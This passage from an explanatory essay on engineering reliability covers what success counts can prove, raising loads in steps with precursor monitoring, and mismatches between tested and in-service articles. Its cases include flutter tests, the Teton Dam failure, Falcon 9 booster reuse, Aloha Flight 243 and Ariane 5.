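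The method also allows for no failures. A single failure shows that the system had a fault, so the prior confidence that it had none drops to zero, and the worst-case forecast drops with it. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and they have to build a new argument for whatever they put back into service.

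### What the counts assume

All these calculations assume the chance of failure is the same at every use, which is false for anything that wears out. After 5,000 loadings at 4.7 tons, Laplace's rule would have given Fairbairn's girder a 97% chance of surviving another 175, but the girder lasted no longer than that. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of the system's life, which takes even more testing.

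The conservative method has the same problem. Its worst case covers every constant rate of failure, but wear can produce a worse result than any constant rate would. In the example of the 1,000 tanks, all 136 flawed ones might survive the first 50 fillings and burst before the 550th. The 50 successes would then leave the owner's confidence in 500 more fillings at 86.4%, the same as before the first filling.

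The calculations also assume that trials are independent, but the fillings of one tank may share a hidden cause of success. If its pressure gauge has always read 25% too high, the wall stress has never exceeded 200 MPa and will first reach 250 MPa at the first filling after somebody replaces the gauge. Fifty fillings with the faulty gauge provide no better evidence about 250 MPa than one.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how confidence changes when assessors allow for the possibility that test results are correlated. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every success adds confidence. But if the assessor thinks there is any chance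 that successes come in clusters, the worst-case confidence rises for a while and then falls as the successes continue. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is excellent, but it may also mean that all the tests were easy or that the checking missed the failures.

Salako and Zhao found that confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system might have no faults at all, although it still can't reach 100%. With 70% prior confidence in a faultless system and a 10% suspicion of clustering, confidence would level off at about 88% in the worst case. They also found that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out the most extreme form of clustering, in which every test has the same result.

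Finally, the system and its use must stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter, and say that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. They accept evidence from an earlier version of a system if engineers can show that the changes didn't make it less safe, but that requires a judgement about the changes, which engineers can't make by counting successes.

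### The objection that nobody reasons this way

Many engineers distrust the whole approach. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to treating software failures as random events, as engineers treat hardware failures. They note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such statistics, while DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, rejects them. Ladkin (2022) argues in reply, in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, that their examples violate the model's conditions, such as independent trials with a constant chance of failure. On that view, the examples show only that people can misapply the model. Littlewood and Strigini also defended the use of probability in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

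Engineers can speak of software's chance of failing even though it does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state. The chance comes from the inputs, which vary unpredictably, and from the engineers' ignorance of which inputs would cause a failure. Similarly, whether a tank bursts depends on its cracks, temperature and pressure, and the owner doesn't know all of these exactly.

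In good practice, engineers don't reason from counts alone. They know what a tank is made of and how its steel cracks, and a calculation that ignores this leaves out their best evidence, so Laplace's 9% is not a good reason to scrap the tank. But people do argue from bare counts, as NASA's managers did when they treated the Shuttle's successful flights as a reason to accept damage to its seals. The rule of three shows how little such a count can prove even if every assumption behind the rule holds.

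Engineering knowledge can also be wrong. De Havilland's engineers were sure that no Comet cabin would fail by fatigue. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can count such knowledge as prior confidence, but must state how likely it is to be wrong. According to the tank owner's calculation from the proof test, the worst crack the test could have missed would take about 10,200 fillings to burst the tank. If the owner is 95% sure of that calculation and all its assumptions, the formula gives the tank at least a 96% chance of surviving 500 more fillings. The 50 successes add only one percentage point of that, and even that point depends on the tank not wearing out.

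## Raising the limit step by step

So far the owner of the example tank has treated each filling as a pass or a fail. But a machine may change before it breaks, and an owner who measures the changes can learn more from each use than by counting successes. Engineers use such measurements to reach loads that nobody has tried. They raise the load a little, take readings, and continue only if the readings look right. Test pilots take new aircraft to higher speeds this way, and engineers use the same method to fill new reservoirs.

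A precursor is a measurable change that comes before failure and early enough to act on. The argument for raising a limit in steps has five premises:

1. The machine shows a precursor before it fails.
2. Somebody measures that precursor.
3. Each step is smaller than the gap between the load at which the precursor appears and the load at which the machine fails.
4. The earlier steps have not harmed the machine.
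5. Somebody will stop when the rule says stop.

The gap between the first precursor and failure determines how many steps engineers need. Suppose a structure shows its first precursor at 90% of its failure load, and engineers take a reading just below that point and see nothing. If they then raise the load by less than 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 is 1.11), the precursor appears and the structure survives. A larger increase may break it without warning. Doubling the load therefore takes at least seven steps. If the precursor appears only at 98% of the failure load, each step must stay below about 2%, and doubling the load takes at least 35 steps. If there is no precursor, even a small step may break the structure without warning.

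### Flutter tests

When a gust hits an aircraft's wing, the wing vibrates briefly and stops, because the air and the structure absorb the energy. Above a certain speed, the airflow adds more energy to the vibration than the wing loses, so the vibration grows by itself and can tear the wing off within seconds. Engineers call this flutter. Damping measures how quickly a vibration dies away, and flutter starts when damping falls to zero, so falling damping is its precursor.

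According to *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), early pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe began shaking aircraft at higher and higher airspeeds and plotting how strongly they responded. A steep rise meant flutter was near. German engineers used the method successfully until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking the aircraft and recording its response was inadequate. When American engineers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941, they avoided destroying it "by the narrowest of margins".

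Test crews now hold the aircraft at a series of speeds. At each one they shake it, for example by moving its control surfaces or small vanes on its wingtips, and calculate the damping from how the vibration fades. They then project the trend to the next speed. Suppose damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 4% at 340. A straight line through those points reaches 3% at 360 knots and zero at 420, the predicted flutter speed. If the crew's limit is 2%, they will stop at 380 knots, 40 short of that speed. The process is slow, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 shaking runs to cover its basic range of speeds and altitudes. Projecting damping is still the typical practice when makers certify aircraft, according to *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026).

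The method worked on a KC-135 tanker fitted with upturned wingtips. As speed rose, two of its vibrations, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second, began to interact, and damping fell gradually until the crew judged it unsafe to continue. Engineers could check the projection on an F-16 carrying a particular set of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks. With that load, the vibration grew only to a limited size, so the pilot could safely fly to the speed at which damping reached zero. A straight line through the earlier readings had predicted that speed closely.

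However, engineers can measure damping only if they shake the aircraft hard enough. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* (Stringham and Lenk, 1958) reports a case of flutter at a lower speed than the aircraft had already flown. In Kehoe's account, the crew first shook the tail with sharp rudder movements, which caused no flutter. When they used small explosive thrusters instead, the tail fluttered at a speed 5 knots lower. An Australian Transavia PL12 passed its flutter tests in 1986, then shook violently on a later flight in rough weather, which disturbed it more than the tests had. In both cases, crews had already flown at a speed at which the aircraft could flutter and had taken their safe return as evidence of stability.

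Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, compared several methods on a small test wing. Methods that used only flight data, including the projection of damping, predicted the flutter speed poorly from low-speed readings and became accurate only as the wing approached that speed. Crews therefore have to fly close to the flutter speed to learn what it is. Partly for this reason, American rules also require a margin. Airliner makers must show by analysis that the aircraft would not flutter at 15% above its design dive speed, which is faster than test pilots fly. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe research flights in which NASA's uncrewed X-56A flew beyond its flutter speed while a control system suppressed the vibration.

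### Filling a dam for the first time

Boreholes sample only a tiny part of the ground under a dam, so its designers have to guess at some of what lies between them. The American engineer Ralph Peck described a way to deal with this in his lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). Engineers design for the most probable conditions, then calculate what their instruments should read in those conditions and in the worst conditions the evidence allows. They also decide in advance how to respond to each bad reading. During construction, they compare the readings with the predictions and change the design if necessary. ICE's *What is the observational method?* adds that engineers can use the method to avoid building more than the ground requires.

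Peck warned against using the method without a plan of action for every unfavourable situation that the observations might reveal. The observations must also be reliable, cover the processes that matter, and reach people in a form that encourages prompt action.

Engineers can apply the method to filling a reservoir by raising the water in stages and pausing at each. They measure water pressure inside the dam, settlement of its crest, and seepage, the water that leaks through or around it. Suppose they expect seepage of 10 litres a second with the reservoir half full, and 40 in the worst plausible case. They might continue filling if they measured 12, hold the level and investigate if they measured 30, and open the outlets if the seepage turned muddy, whatever its rate. Muddy seepage can mean that water is washing soil out of the dam. This leaves a channel that carries more water and washes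 out more soil, and the dam may eventually collapse.

Two US Bureau of Reclamation dams had this problem while their reservoirs were filling for the first time. In September 1965, leaking water carved a large hole in the downstream face of Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming. Operators opened the outlets and lowered the reservoir by several feet a day, and the dam survived.

The original plan for Teton Dam in Idaho limited the rise of its reservoir to 1 foot a day. The Bureau of Reclamation raised the limit to 2 feet a day in March 1976, ahead of the spring snowmelt. In May the water rose even faster because the main outlet was unfinished and the operators could not release enough water. Workers saw clear springs downstream on 3 June and muddy water coming out beside the dam early on 5 June. Bulldozer drivers pushed material into the growing hole until two bulldozers fell in. The dam broke just before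 noon, with the reservoir nearly full, and the flood killed 11 people.

Peck served on the panel that investigated the failure. The panel found that the agency had put too few instruments in the dam and its foundation to keep the engineers on site fully informed. It also concluded that filling the reservoir more slowly would only have delayed the failure. The engineers would have had more time, but they would still have needed instruments to find the leak and an outlet big enough to lower the water.

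### Strain gauges and acoustic emission

Engineers commonly use strain gauges and acoustic sensors to watch for early signs of failure in a structure. A strain gauge is a small metal grid glued to a surface. When the surface stretches, so does the grid, and its electrical resistance rises. In an undamaged structure, strain normally increases in proportion to load. If the wall of a diving hull shortens by 0.1% at a depth of 1,000 metres and 0.2% at 2,000, engineers expect 0.3% at 3,000. A reading of 0.35%, or a gauge that does not return to zero at the surface, suggests that something has yielded, bent or separated. But a gauge measures only the material under it, so damage a short distance away may not change the reading.

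Acoustic emission can cover a larger area. When a crack jumps forward or a fibre snaps, it sends a tiny pulse of sound through the material, usually too high-pitched for people to hear. Engineers attach sensors to the surface and compare arrival times to locate the source. If sound travels at 5,000 metres a second in a steel wall, and a pulse reaches one sensor 0.1 milliseconds before it reaches a second, the source is half a metre closer to the first sensor. If the source is on the straight line between the two, it is 25 centimetres from the midpoint, towards the first sensor.

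In 1950 the German engineer Joseph Kaiser reported what is now called the Kaiser effect: a metal that has already carried a load makes little sound when loaded again, until the load passes its previous maximum. The example tank has held 375 MPa, so it should be nearly silent each time its owner fills it to 250 MPa. A noisy filling would suggest new damage.

Silence proves less. In a simplified model, a crack makes no sound until the stress intensity at its tip exceeds its previous maximum, which it reached during the proof test. The proof stress was 1.5 times the working stress, and stress intensity rises with the square root of the crack's depth, so a crack must become 1.5², or 2.25, times as deep before an ordinary filling makes it audible.

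| Depth at the proof test | Depth when the crack becomes audible | Silent fillings | Fillings left before the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 4.5 mm | about 17,100 | about 13,900 |
| 5.7 mm | 12.7 mm | about 10,200 | none |

The owner would have ample warning of the smaller crack. The larger crack, the worst that could have survived the proof test, would make no noise until the filling that burst the tank. Real cracks are often noisier, because they strain fresh metal as they grow and their faces rub together. But the owner can't count on that without recordings of such cracks growing to failure in the same steel.

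The Kaiser effect breaks down in damaged composites, such as carbon or glass fibres in resin. Broken surfaces rub together, the resin slowly shifts load from one fibre to another, and weakened fibres snap at loads they carried before. Engineers measure the breakdown with the Felicity ratio, the load at which the sound returns divided by the previous highest load. If a composite tank has held 400 bar and starts to make noise at 360 bar on the next filling, its ratio is 0.9. A ratio that falls from one loading to the next is a sign of growing damage.

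The amount of noise is harder to interpret. New composites are often noisiest the first time they are loaded, because the weakest fibres break first. The quiet that follows may mean that the structure has settled, but it doesn't show how much strength remains. OceanGate relied on an acoustic alarm to warn of trouble in the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible Titan.

### Failures with little or no warning

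Some structures bend visibly before they buckle. Consider a slender column with a theoretical buckling load of 100 kilonewtons (kN) and a slight initial bow of 1 mm. Its extra sideways bend is

δ = δ₀ × P ÷ (Pc − P)

where δ₀ is the initial bow, P is the load and Pc is the buckling load. The column bends by 1 mm at 50 kN, 4 mm at 80 kN and 9 mm at 90 kN. Because the formula has only two unknowns, engineers can calculate the buckling load from the first two readings, without going above 80 kN.

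This method fails for thin shells because they can collapse suddenly with hardly any visible change beforehand, so a crew raising the load in steps would see normal readings until the shell collapsed. Engineers also can't reliably calculate how close the collapse is, because of the imperfections that knockdown factors allow for.

Brittle fracture gives equally little warning. Suppose the makers of the example tank had raised its stress from 250 MPa to 375 MPa in steps of 25 MPa, and the steel had contained a crack 6 mm deep. At 350 MPa, the stress intensity would have been 48 MPa√m, just below the toughness of 50 MPa√m. Strain gauges elsewhere on the wall would still have shown strain rising in proportion to stress, because a small crack barely affects the stiffness of a large tank. The tank would have burst on the next step, at 375 MPa. Fairbairn's cast-iron bars behaved the same way.

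Even flutter, which often gives good warning, can start abruptly. Kehoe notes that an aircraft may go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and doubts that current methods could predict this in time. If damping were 6% at 300, 320 and 340 knots, then dropped to zero between 345 and 355, engineers would project 6% at 360 knots, but the aircraft would flutter before reaching that speed. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test speeds the most critical part of the process, because engineers then have only the raw sensor traces to watch and must rely on intuition and experience.

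### When monitoring can stand in for margin

Engineers can accept a smaller margin in exchange for monitoring only if they know what the warning signal looks like and how long before failure it appears. They learn this by testing similar articles to failure, because recordings from a machine that has never failed show only how it behaves while working. The F-16 projection was good evidence for that aircraft because a pilot had flown it to the predicted point.

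Breaking a few hulls doesn't prove that a warning always precedes failure. If engineers crushed five hulls and all five gave a warning, the standard calculation for a run of successes would still allow, at 95% confidence, that up to 45% of such hulls give none. Reducing that figure to 5% would take 59 hulls, all giving a warning. A builder who can afford to break only two or three needs a physical reason to expect the warning every time, such as knowing that the hull always fails by a slow separation of layers that the sensors can detect.

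The signal also has to come early enough to act on. A pilot can slow an aircraft within seconds of seeing damping fall, but operators may need days to lower a reservoir, and a deep submersible may take an hour or more to reach the surface. An alarm ten minutes before failure would help the pilot but not the submersible's crew.

Monitoring could work well for the example tank. Suppose an inspector can use ultrasound to detect when a crack in its welds has deepened by 1 mm. By the Paris law, the worst crack the proof test could have missed would take about 2,400 fillings to grow that much, and about 7,800 more to burst the tank. Scanning every 1,000 fillings would therefore give several chances to catch it. Over the 550 fillings the owner wants, the crack should grow by only 0.2 mm, which the scan would miss. A scan that found no change would still rule out growth more than about four times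 as fast as predicted.

### Repeating the top load

A series of rising loads can show that a machine withstands the top load once, but it says little about how many times. Suppose engineers load a part ten times, starting at 10% of the top load and adding 10% each time. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, as in the earlier examples, the total damage, counted in loadings at the top load, is

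0.1⁵ + 0.2⁵ + … + 0.9⁵ + 1⁵ = 2.2

The ten loadings together test the part's endurance about as much as two at the highest load. With a life factor of 4, they would not justify even one use in service. Fairbairn's girder also passed every lighter load before it failed.

Engineers can infer endurance from the top load only if they know how damage grows afterwards, as they do for the cracks in the example tank. Otherwise they have to raise the number of cycles in steps too.

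### Falcon 9's fleet leaders

An operator with several copies of a machine can run one for more cycles than the rest, so that wear shows up there first. Engineers call that machine the fleet leader. NASA relied on long-running turbines in this way for the Shuttle's engines.

SpaceX uses fleet leaders for the boosters, or first stages, of its Falcon 9 rockets, which land after launch and fly again. According to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Building Airline-Type Flight Ops For Launch*, the company expected the version it introduced in 2018 to fly ten times before major refurbishment. Jon Edwards, the vice president in charge of Falcon, said the engineers had thought the boosters might last for dozens of flights but "needed to pick something to qualify it to". As the leading boosters reached nine and ten flights in 2021, engineers retested every flight component, from batteries to propulsion parts,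 on a shaking table for four times the fatigue life that 15 flights would use. SpaceX then raised the limit to 15.

In 2023 SpaceX was working to certify boosters for 20 flights on launches of its own Starlink satellites. Space Explored (2024) then reported that the company would qualify them for up to 40. In February 2026 Tribou, in *SpaceX fleet-leading booster makes record 33rd trip to space*, described 40 as the target for the leading booster, B1067. B1067 entered service in June 2021 and was due to make its 37th flight in August 2026 (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to launch Starlink mission on a Falcon booster’s record-breaking 37th flight*, 2026). By early October the record was 37 (Mogg, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*, 2026).

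Much of this fits the step-by-step argument. The leader's flight count rises one flight at a time, and some parts show measurable wear long before they fail. For instance, a moving tube that carries oxidiser to the engines has three seals, and engineers can detect a leak between them before all three have failed. Aviation Week describes routine checks after every flight, periodic maintenance every six or seven flights, and the most thorough inspections for the fleet leaders and all crewed missions. If the booster isn't wearing out, moving from 37 flights to 40 is a short extrapolation, well within the confidence horizon of a record that long.

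SpaceX also limits what it would lose in a failure by using its most-flown boosters mostly to launch its own Starlink satellites instead of customers' cargo. NASA, by contrast, had certified only boosters with five or fewer flights for its astronauts as of 2023. Starlink launches heat boosters more than other missions do, which makes the record of the most-flown boosters more useful for predicting how boosters will perform on gentler flights. In August 2024, the booster with the most flights at the time toppled over in flames after landing from its 23rd. The rocket's upper stage had already carried the satellites onward, so SpaceX lost only the booster.

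The leader is not far ahead of the others, however. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launches for 35th time*, reports that a second booster had come within one flight of the record by July. Suppose the only evidence were that one booster had lasted 37 flights, and that booster lives varied as little as in the most favourable case worked out earlier (a Weibull shape of 4). We could then say with 95% confidence that at least 83% of boosters would last half as many flights, but only that at least 9% would last 35. Under the FAA's rule for airliners still in fatigue testing, a test article with 37 cycles would limit the others to 18. SpaceX's case for flying several boosters more than 30 times therefore depends mainly on its component tests and inspections. If it kept the same factor of four for a limit of 40 flights, its parts would have to survive the equivalent of 160 flights on the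 shaking table.

A shaking table tests only for vibration, but some failures have other causes. In March 2020 an engine shut down during a Starlink launch, most likely because cleaning fluid left over from refurbishment had ignited. A vibration test would not have revealed that problem. In February 2021 hot gas entered an engine compartment and burned through wiring. Both times the other eight engines made up for the loss and the satellites reached orbit, but the boosters crashed on landing. Bill Gerstenmaier, SpaceX's vice president for build and flight reliability, said he worried most about the "unknown unknown", where analysis shows plenty of margin but conditions in flight differ from the model.

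SpaceX has also removed some checks as it has gained experience. It used to fire a booster's engines on the ground whenever engineers had removed one of them, but later did so only if they had removed three. Gerstenmaier pointed out that all 14 flights that skipped this test had launched on the first attempt. Those 14 successes alone can't rule out a failure rate of 19%. His stronger argument is that engineers check the reconnected joints for leaks and sensors can stop a launch up to half a second before lift-off. He also thinks too much checking can do harm. At NASA, he said, engineers took the Shuttle's engines apart so often that testing wore out components and used up more of their life than flight did.

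The remaining weak point is the rule for stopping. SpaceX has raised its target from 10 flights to 15, 20 and then 40 as its leading boosters approached each target. In 2021 it tested the parts before allowing the extra flights, whereas NASA relaxed the rule for its turbine blades after cracks had appeared. Even so, a limit that an operator expects to raise protects the fleet only if a bad test result or inspection would actually ground the boosters.

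## Whether the tested article matches the one in use

When SpaceX's engineers test a booster part on a shaking table, they learn how it behaves there. To conclude anything about flights, they have to judge that the table resembles flight in the respects that make parts fail. They can't base that judgement on the test alone, because shaking the part for longer would not reveal whether flight does something to it that the table doesn't. Firing an engine on a stand would require the same judgement about the stand.

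Trevor Pinch and Donald MacKenzie, sociologists who study how engineers test machines, put the judgement of whether a tested article matches the one in use at the centre of their accounts of testing. Pinch wrote in 1993 that tests get engineers closer to the real world, "but not all the way", and Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, applies this remark to an airliner accident. UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch*, course notes on Pinch's work with Harry Collins, quotes another remark, that "things appear similar or different depending on the context of use." Two steel tanks built to the same drawings are alike to someone asking whether they will hold pressure today, but may be quite different to someone asking how long they will last, if one of them has stood by the sea.

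People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about what they prove. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, uses MacKenzie's idea to explain the long argument over American missile defence. In the flight tests, an interceptor tried to hit a dummy warhead in space. The defenders usually knew when the attack would come and from which direction. The dummy also carried a GPS transmitter or a radar beacon, because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight unaided. After two early flights that only observed the targets, officials cut the number and complexity of the decoys. Critics said the interceptor could not tell a realistic decoy from a warhead. The interceptor hit one target in three attempts between 1999 and 2000, but even three hits would not have shown whether an enemy's attack would look like the tests.

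Spinardi found that early deployment led to easier tests, because officials needed the tests to succeed in public. Its supporters had expected it to make tests more realistic. MacKenzie found that some engineers who tested nuclear missiles privately doubted how far the results applied to wartime launches. People further from the work tend to be more confident in the results, because they don't see the assumptions that go into a test.

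Regulators sometimes settle whether a test is similar enough to real use by writing a standard. To certify a jet engine, its makers fire birds into it while it runs at full power. LSE's *Epistemological Chicken* lists one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each, and a volley of sixteen weighing three ounces each. The makers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. According to Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, experts still dispute the species, numbers and speeds. A standard makes tests comparable with one another, but the birds an engine meets in service may differ from those in the test.

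### A cabin that passed its test

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying as Aloha Airlines Flight 243 lost an 18-foot length of its cabin at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death, and the pilots landed the damaged aircraft. Boeing had pressurised half a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times in its fatigue test, twice the planned life, without producing a major crack. The company later tested an old airframe, which also behaved as calculated.

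The designers had also planned for a tear. They divided the skin into 10-inch panels bordered by straps, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, and they allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. They expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the skin by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, which tore as they had intended.

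Boeing's test had reproduced the number of flights, but not the Aloha aircraft's corrosion or poorly bonded joints. The aircraft dated from 1969 and made short flights between islands in warm, salty air. Boeing had bonded the overlapping skin sheets of its early 737s with glue on a tape that workers had to keep refrigerated. If they applied the tape too cold, it gathered condensation, and if they let it get too warm, the glue began to set early. Either mistake weakened the joint. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put more load on the rivets. Tiny cracks beside neighbouring rivets then joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

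Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a well-founded but wrong belief, and argues that more careful engineering could not have prevented it. That is open to dispute. The US accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, although the airline replied that it had followed the rules. The industry also already knew that flawed joints in some early 737s led to cracks. Engineers had noticed the mismatch but wrongly thought the cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

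A single aircraft can also differ from its approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it in place. No fatigue test of the design could have found the missing bolts. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls securing bolts properly about "the lowest-hanging fruit" of high-reliability engineering.

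The users and climate can also differ from those in the tests. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, much of the reliability data on their rifles stopped being useful, because the air was humid and soldiers' discipline had changed. The Comet test section differed from the aircraft in service because it had been through earlier overloads.

### Why a larger part is weaker

Engineers often test a scale model because breaking the full-size part would cost too much, as OceanGate did with one-third-scale models of Titan's hull. A part three times as long, wide and thick as its model has 27 times the volume. If each part breaks at its worst flaw, as a chain breaks at its weakest link, the full-size part behaves like 27 models joined together. At a stress that would break 1 model in 100, the full-size part has a 1 − 0.99²⁷ chance of breaking, or about 24%.

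The Weibull formula, used earlier for how long parts last, also describes how strong they are. The share of models that survive a stress σ is

e^−(σ/σ₀)^m

where σ₀ sets the typical strength and m, the Weibull modulus, is the shape (a higher value means less scatter). The full-size part survives only if all 27 pieces do, so its share is

e^−27(σ/σ₀)^m

The two shares are equal when the stress on the full-size part is lower by a factor of 27^(1/m). For a modulus m of 20, that factor is 1.18, so the full-size part is about 15% weaker. A designer who took the strength from the model and chose a safety factor of 1.5 would have an actual safety factor of 1.27.

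| Weibull modulus | Loss of strength if flaws lie throughout the volume | Loss of strength if flaws lie only on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 20% |
| 20 | 15% | 10% |
| 40 | 8% | 5% |

The surface figures are smaller because a part three times the size has only nine times the surface. Moduli fitted to tests on carbon-fibre and glass-fibre composites range from about 13 to 41, and breaking a handful of models shows only roughly where in that range a material lies.

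The calculation assumes that one bad flaw can break the part. Ductile metals often stretch instead, as the Comet test section did at its window corners, so this size effect matters most for brittle materials and composites. The two parts must also have the same shape and stress pattern, and must fail in the same way. For example, a shell that buckles elastically doesn't become weaker with size if its dents scale in proportion.

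*Scale effects in the response and failure of fiber reinforced composite laminates* describes tests on carbon-fibre specimens of several sizes. Results from small specimens correctly predicted how much large ones would stretch and bend under load, but not the load at which they would break. With some fibre arrangements, the way the specimens broke also changed with size. An engineer could therefore find that a scale model's strain readings match those of the real part and still be wrong about the part's strength.

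The assumption most likely to be false is that the full-size part contains the same kinds of flaw as the model. A thicker composite wall needs more layers and takes longer to make, and its inside may cure at a different rate from its surface, so it can contain wrinkles and voids that no small model has. Researchers have found that large components have lower compressive strength than small samples, and they attribute the difference to such defects. If the full-size part has these defects, 15% is too small a correction. *Measuring the notched compressive strength of composite laminates* warns that extrapolating from small specimens without allowing for scale could be dangerous, and that applying a large factor to be safe can make structures needlessly heavy.

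### Ariane 5's borrowed software

Reusing a proven part avoids the problems of scale and manufacture, and software can be reused exactly because copies are identical and don't wear out. But on 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because of software that had worked on Ariane 4 without this failure (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

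The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out how it was pointing and moving. Part of their software aligned the units on the launch pad and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could resume without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its countdown was different, but the designers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to alter software that worked.

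One number in that routine grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active one shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist. The rocket turned sideways to the airflow and broke apart.

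The programmers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, believing that physical limits or a large margin would keep those three in range. Ariane 4's flight path did keep horizontal speed in range, so no number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have exposed the fault.

The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The supplier did rigorously test the unit under physical conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this but found a "definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or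 earlier use.

ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would switch the alignment routine off after lift-off and feed real flight paths to the units' electronics in tests. The Board also wanted every critical device to have declared limits. If the software's specification had included an operating limit for horizontal speed, someone could have checked on paper whether Ariane 5's flight path exceeded it.

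### What airliners have and one-off machines lack

Ariane 5's designers could have found their mismatch, and the Board said which test would have revealed it. Downer's broader argument is about mismatches that nobody thinks to look for. A test might differ from use in endless ways, and engineers have no rigorous method of checking that they have considered all the important ones. This matters little for most products, but even a small oversight ruins the calculation for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. By this reasoning, nobody should be able to certify an airliner from tests, yet airliners are about as reliable as regulators calculate.

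Downer's explanation, developed at book length in *Rational Accidents* (2024), is that regulators rely more on the service records of earlier aircraft than on the tests. Manufacturers investigated their accidents for decades, corrected the faults they found, and changed designs so little that each lesson still applied to the next aircraft. They adopted composite materials and electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Someone building a single machine, or a new kind of machine, can use the same calculations but lacks the billions of hours of service that support them.

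Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the usual design. Fourteen entered service and made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer infers that it was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. At a rate of one crash per million flights, the chance of a crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 5%. Concorde was therefore probably less safe, but one crash is too few to tell by how much. By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would only have shown that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000.

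Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, replied to such arguments that engineers look for what is useful, not for perfect truth. The historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". A test has to match use only in the respects that affect failure, and engineers know what those are for familiar failure modes. The example tank's temperature affects how its cracks grow, but its paint doesn't. A large margin also makes an exact match unnecessary. If the tank's cracks grew ten times as fast in service as in the laboratory, the worst crack that the proof test could have missed would still take about 1,000 fillings to burst it. Engineers can also make a test harsher than service, so they need to show only that service is no worse than the test.

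This is a good reply for any machine whose failure modes engineers know, which includes most of what they build. Downer's argument against certifying a rate of one failure in a billion hours doesn't show that a one-off machine can't be safe enough for a risk of 1 in 1,000. But margin and harsh tests protect only against conditions that somebody has thought to vary. Ariane 5's guidance units passed tests of heat, vibration and similar conditions that were harsher than necessary, then failed because of a speed that nobody had tried. Engineers eventually discover such dangers when a machine is in service, but if it operates only a few dozen times, they may not discover them until there is an accident.

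### Putting a number on lost relevance

When a system or its surroundings change, engineers tend either to count the old record in full or to discard it. The standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. Small changes usually don't ruin a system's reliability, though they occasionally do, so they would discount the old record somewhat rather than discard it.

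Their method asks an assessor how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. The assessor needs an argument for that. Suppose a self-driving car meets hard scenarios, such as wet roads in the dark, 14% of the time in winter and 9% in summer. If it fails in 1 of every 1,000 hard scenarios and 1 of every 100,000 easy ones, its chance of failure per scenario is

winter: 0.14 × 0.001 + 0.86 × 0.00001 = 0.00015
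summer: 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.91 × 0.00001 = 0.00010

The assessor can conclude that summer is safer without knowing the two failure rates, as long as the car fails more often in hard scenarios than in easy ones and neither rate changes with the season. A rate might change if, say, low sun or crowds of cyclists made the car fail more often in scenarios the assessor had classed as easy.

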